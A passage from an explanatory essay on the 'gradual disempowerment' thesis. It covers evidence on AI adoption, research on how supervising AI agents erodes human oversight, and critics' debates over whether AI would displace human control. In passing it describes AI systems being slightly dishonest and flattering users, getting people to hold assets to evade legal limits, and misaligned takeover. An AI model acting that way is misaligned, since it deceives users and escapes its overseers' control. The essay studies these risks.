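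This conflicts with Duvenaud's thesis that competition leaves employers little choice. The interviews don't resolve the conflict, because they took place while companies were still experimenting and few had gained or lost much from their decisions. A better test would be whether companies that keep people in demanding roles can still match their rivals' costs in five or ten years.

AI is not yet central to most American businesses. About a quarter of them use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. These figures show how widely AI is used but are a poor measure of its influence,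 because a company counts as a user whether its AI corrects spelling or sets prices.

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on other people's research to argue that supervising AI wears down the abilities needed to supervise it. An AI agent carries out many steps on its own and often stops to ask for permission. After enough requests, people approve them without paying much attention. The agent also produces plans and results faster than anyone can review them, so people take shortcuts. For example, experienced software developers have assumed that code is correct because it passed its tests.

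The supervisor also gets less practice over time. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They add that companies often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could make the next model worse. But they think better design can help, for instance by building in pauses and rotating people between tasks.

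Mitchell and colleagues' argument about the skills a person keeps is compatible with the MIT finding, because Armstrong and Shah looked at the skills a job requires. A hospital may still require a fully trained radiologist to check every AI reading, even if that radiologist now reads few scans unaided and is slowly getting worse at it.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from losing power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost only the skill. The radiologist's case is different, because their judgment is the only reason to have them check the scan. There is still little evidence that supervising AI agents wears down people's judgment, and confirming it would take long-term studies of the same people.

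### Voters and data centres

In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, conducted before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that a nonprofit tested seven chatbots and found that 14% of the answers they gave in October about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. A wrong deadline could stop someone from voting, but neither the poll nor the test shows how many votes AI changed or prevented.

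In the same elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The AI industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters can evidently still stop a rich industry from building where they live, which supports critics who say that the thesis ignores resistance.

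The votes are weaker evidence about AI replacing people. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and the measures didn't address who should do a town's work or make its decisions. A town that keeps out a data centre can't stop local employers from using one in another state. Duvenaud also argues that people's political power weakens after their work has lost its value. In 2026 most working-age Americans still had jobs and paid taxes on their wages, so both he and his critics would expect resistance to succeed now.

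The votes against data centers also contrast with the evidence about how people respond to AI as users. People often prefer AI's poems and medical advice, and they approve of conversations in which it makes decisions for them. Someone can consistently want a service and not want its power supply next door, but choices about using AI matter more to Duvenaud's thesis than votes on data centers. In his account, replacement happens through millions of small decisions about what to use and whom to hire, and very few of those are ever put to a vote.

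## How readers, researchers and critics responded

The essay itself seems to have drawn few published responses. Duvenaud's own Schwartz Reisman Institute praised it for raising "urgent questions about human relevance". One online forum post used the essay to argue that people should stay in charge because their institutions have proved themselves over thousands of years. Its author disclosed that an AI model had done most of the phrasing.

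The paper got far more attention than the essay. In the interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said some readers thought the paper had identified a neglected danger, some thought its scenarios were very unlikely, and others thought they were likely but not necessarily bad. He was unsure which group he belonged to.

### Support for the thesis

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than Duvenaud and his coauthors. He considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome if nothing worse happens first, and doubts that people would survive it for long. He also warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

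He thinks the paper should also have stated the assumption that owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own, because waiting for permission slows an AI down. If so, people could own an AI and still have little say in what it does.

Mowshowitz has little faith in the paper's remedies. AI systems barred by law from owning assets could get people to hold the assets for them. Human supervisors who argued with an AI would slow their company down and risk losing their jobs. He says a tax on AI revenue is worth trying, but it will be hard to tell which income to tax if people do most of their work under AI direction. He shares the paper's conclusion but doubts that governments represent people mainly because they tax them, and gives more weight to people's ability to rebel or stop working.

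The staff of 80,000 Hours are more cautious. In their profile of the problem, they call it potentially very important but say they feel very uncertain about how likely the scenarios are. They give four reasons why someone might not prioritize it: advanced AI may help people solve it, it may fall short of an existential catastrophe, there may be no good solutions, or the outcome may not be bad. The third reason differs from the others because a danger can be serious even if nobody knows how to reduce it.

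Some of the follow-up research comes from people close to the authors. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, thanks Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit for mentoring. Such work can develop the idea, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders find the idea convincing.

### Would loyal AI advisers prevent it?

The main technical objection starts from the paper's own assumption that AI systems do what their users want. Such an AI would presumably warn its user that people were losing influence, and help to stop it. Shareholders who want to keep their money and presidents who want to keep their power would have selfish reasons to listen. Duvenaud, who credits the objection to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others, called it an obvious point that the paper had not directly addressed.

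His first reply is that people can see a bad outcome coming and still fail to prevent it. He told 80,000 Hours that many people who make clickbait videos know what they are doing, and that viewers often regret watching. But a video maker who switches to long educational programmes loses viewers to those who don't. Giving every video maker a loyal AI wouldn't change that. Similarly, everyone knows that companies tend to become more bureaucratic, but knowing this doesn't stop it from happening.

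Duvenaud thinks the question is whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a truce, or they might race to commit their states to threats they couldn't take back, and states with weaker diplomats might reject a complicated deal for fear that it would eventually lead them to lose their power. Duvenaud says he isn't certain which is more likely.

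Participants in the online debate about the paper used a simple model in which two teams of people and AI compete, and only the more powerful team survives the week. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but insists that its people stay in charge. If that condition reduces team B's power at all, team A wins, and its people may no longer be in charge of anything.

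Critics replied that the condition might put team B at almost no disadvantage, since its AI could pursue power exactly as team A's does and let people decide later how to use what it gained. They also questioned why only one team could survive. But they accepted that team B might have to pause to make its AI trustworthy, and they calculated how this could affect its chance of winning. Suppose team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and it pauses for one month to do work that succeeds half the time. Team B wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6, and the work succeeds. Its chance of winning is therefore 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, compared with 1/2 without the pause.

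That is a heavy loss, but team B suffers it only once. A recurring loss would be worse. If two teams started equal and keeping people in charge reduced team B's relative strength by 1% every week, team B would have only about 59% of team A's strength after a year. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether human control weakens a team once or continually, and the model can't show which.

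Duvenaud's other reply is that ordinary people may never get fully loyal AI. Most people agree that an AI shouldn't help its user build a bomb, but a government might also stop it from helping people organise a very effective protest. Officials would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had what he called "hobbled civilian versions". This danger is plausible and gives a reason to doubt that people would have loyal advisers, but it doesn't show that such advisers would fail.

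Duvenaud calls good advice from AI the biggest reason for hope. Mowshowitz also thinks that asking a trustworthy AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment could work as a fallback, unless people had already taken irreversible steps.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. Its author asks how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the leading AI companies, would lose power if their AI told them the truth. They are few enough to negotiate, and because they would deal with each other repeatedly, they could punish anyone who broke an agreement. The author guesses that if AI systems were aligned, the disempowerment of all humans would be about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power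 or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The notes make a similar point about culture. AI may produce most of it, but if people still have the money, producers will have to give them what they want. People who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are doing well. In the interview, Wiblin put the argument about demand to Duvenaud, crediting it to the researcher Tom Davidson. Duvenaud agreed that people with money would sustain a market for human-friendly culture, but he worries that it would be tiny compared with the culture machines made for each other, which could easily overrun it.

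The author also tries to make the strongest version of the paper's case, and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 companies compete to build the best AI, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Some people insist on honest AI, but they start fewer AI companies and their share of wealth shrinks. The scenario requires AI to be slightly dishonest for many years without trying to seize power. The author questions whether that could last, since people would have millions of AI systems working on alignment. Those systems might solve the problem, or they might be so badly misaligned that a more familiar kind of takeover followed.

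In reply to a similar criticism, Duvenaud said that perhaps the paper should have covered human power grabs. But he thinks the distinction is less clear when change is slow, and asks whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab. The difference may not matter much to most people. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours he would be very afraid of a human dictator who didn't need human citizens. The difference matters more for deciding what to do. If a few people would end up in control, the priority is to limit their power, but if nobody would be in control, even the most powerful people need help to cooperate.

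### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the paper treats people as onlookers. He accuses it of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He says the paper describes only feedback that makes disempowerment worse and leaves out feedback that would slow it down. It also pays little attention to social conflict, although new technology has often provoked such conflict. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed power looms, and in the early 1830s farm workers destroyed threshing machines.

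Jedlička expects AI to divide people too. Those whose jobs depend on AI companies may defend the new order, while those who lose work or independence may organise against it. Skilled professionals may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were. He thinks the European Union may cope better with job losses than the United States because it has stronger workers' rights and social security. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before anyone builds it.

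His criticism that the paper has only self-reinforcing feedback goes too far. Kulveit and colleagues describe explicit control, such as voting, which is corrective feedback, although they expect AI to weaken it. They also ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". The remedies they propose, such as taxes and rules on human oversight, would also be corrective feedback.

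The criticism about conflict is fairer. Jedlička acknowledges that the paper mentions possible revolts, but says it discusses them only in passing and assumes that AI-enhanced security forces would contain them. That assumption may hold once such forces exist, but it doesn't cover the earlier period, when governments still need soldiers and companies still need staff. Some resistance is already happening, as when voters rejected data centres in 2026.

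But Jedlička's examples don't show that resistance works. He says the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also mentions the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, but they had leverage because studios still needed them. Duvenaud expects protest to become harder. He told 80,000 Hours about the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital during the pandemic and honked their horns for weeks, and said people won't have big trucks in the future.

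People may also organise on behalf of AI. In August 2025 OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, and users who had grown attached to the old model protested until the company relented. Duvenaud says this isn't an example of disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted. But it shows that a society of active, organised people could still give AI more resources. Jedlička, too, expects some people to bond with AI while others resist it.

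### Did people ever have control?

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. Others have made the same objection in more detail, arguing that even a large majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably make a particular company switch off an AI model, and that a few people held much of the world's power long before AI.

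Mowshowitz answers that no single group was ever in charge, but that people's preferences and decisions have shaped events more than anything else. Duvenaud concedes more, telling 80,000 Hours that people's control over their governments is already weak, and that this has been tolerable because every government needed them. Bureaucracies and companies can ignore people's wishes too, but he says they have had to keep some humans "happy and healthy enough to actually run them", a need that AI removes.

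Some people who take the thesis seriously think AI extends an older trend in which money and information technology have been turning into influence over people. If they are right, researchers should be able to find people's influence declining already, and it should keep declining as AI spreads. If redundancy is what matters, as Duvenaud argues, little may change while people still have jobs, and then a lot may change quickly. Years with little change would therefore be evidence against the older trend but hardly any against Duvenaud's view, which makes his view harder to test in time.

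Cowen also expects checks and balances to last, because AI systems in China and the United States are unlikely to band together against people. Mowshowitz replies, correctly, that the paper never says they would. He argues that competition between AI systems makes people worse off, because no one can then protect them. But rivals can also limit each other's power, as Cowen says, and Mowshowitz offers little evidence that they would stop doing so.

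### Would losing control be bad?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether people should keep making the decisions. It argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI that would do better.

Duvenaud partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that a good future probably does involve handing most decisions to AI, as long as people would approve of the results if the AI asked them. He opposes a future that results from competition and that nobody wants. He says any successful beings will probably be able to see, remember and communicate, so nobody has to protect those abilities. But children's laughter, family farms and particular languages might disappear because they give no competitive advantage.

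A common reply is that people a thousand years ago would have been wrong to fix their values forever, so people today would be too. Duvenaud calls this an optical illusion, because people judge the past by their own values and so it looks worse the further back they go. By the same standard, a future with different values would look worse too.

Wiblin objected that this assumes there are no moral facts apart from what people think. If there are, locking in the moral views of the year 1000 would have preserved real mistakes, just as locking in its science would have, and today's views may contain mistakes too. Duvenaud answered that even if moral facts exist, successors shaped by competition would care about growth, not moral truth. His ethical position therefore depends on his prediction about competition. He also said that people who want their values to keep improving can make that wish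 permanent. This avoids the objection, but a rule that allows unlimited change doesn't protect farms or languages.

The interests of AI systems raise a harder problem. Wiblin imagined a future in which AI systems can suffer, and people ignore this and exploit them forever. Someone who cared about that might want AI to take over. Duvenaud replied that AI systems still competing with each other might create their own mistreated underclass. That is possible, but it is no reason to expect people to treat AI well. When a reader of the paper suggested seeing AI systems as people and sharing control with them, Duvenaud asked whether he could have all the reader's stuff. His serious point was that people can care about AI without AI caring about them.

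### Duvenaud's estimate of doom

Wiblin asked Duvenaud how he would divide the probability of a bad outcome between sudden and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud instead gave a single estimate of "something like 70% to 80%" for the chance of doom by 2100. By doom he meant a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, which could include futures where people are not literally dead but have, for example, been forced to become poor digital copies that are never run.

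Duvenaud's estimate depends heavily on the definition. He said it would be 5% to 10% if he considered it good for competition to produce whatever beings it favours. The remaining danger would be that one dominant power fixed the wrong values in place. Most of his higher figure therefore depends on his judgements that competition will win and that a world shaped by it would be worth little.

Duvenaud was unsure about the first. He pointed out that every past empire that tried to make its values permanent had failed, and that human bodies can't fully suppress cancer even though they police their own cells. But he called his intuitions very weak and said no one should take his answer very seriously. Wiblin leaned the other way, expecting either that one group would take over or that the major powers would agree to divide up resources. Since Duvenaud's estimate also includes sudden takeovers,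 readers can't use it as the probability of gradual disempowerment.

### Wider attention in late 2026

On 19 October 2026, 21 months after the paper appeared, CBS News presented gradual disempowerment as a scenario its readers had never heard of. The article opens with the digital assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI keep releasing, and a researcher calls the danger "a civilization-scale problem". The reporter, Shaun Raviv, holds a fellowship funded by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports AI reporting, so the article isn't clear evidence that newsrooms were taking up the idea on their own.

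In November Teslo (2026), a writer who had recently moved to San Francisco, criticised people who support "handover", the idea that humanity should let a benevolent and extremely powerful AI direct its future. In *Handing over humanity*, she says she was surprised that many people there considered this one of the better outcomes. She asks when most of humanity would have agreed to it, what democracy would mean in such a world, and how people would remain useful to one another.

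Duvenaud worries that people could lose control without ever deciding to, whereas supporters of handover would give it up deliberately. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart. Teslo quotes a man who is helping to build superintelligence at a big AI lab and expects AI to rule over everyone permanently. He told her that he would have preferred a different outcome, but that nobody could stop superintelligence now and he saw no other option for humanity.
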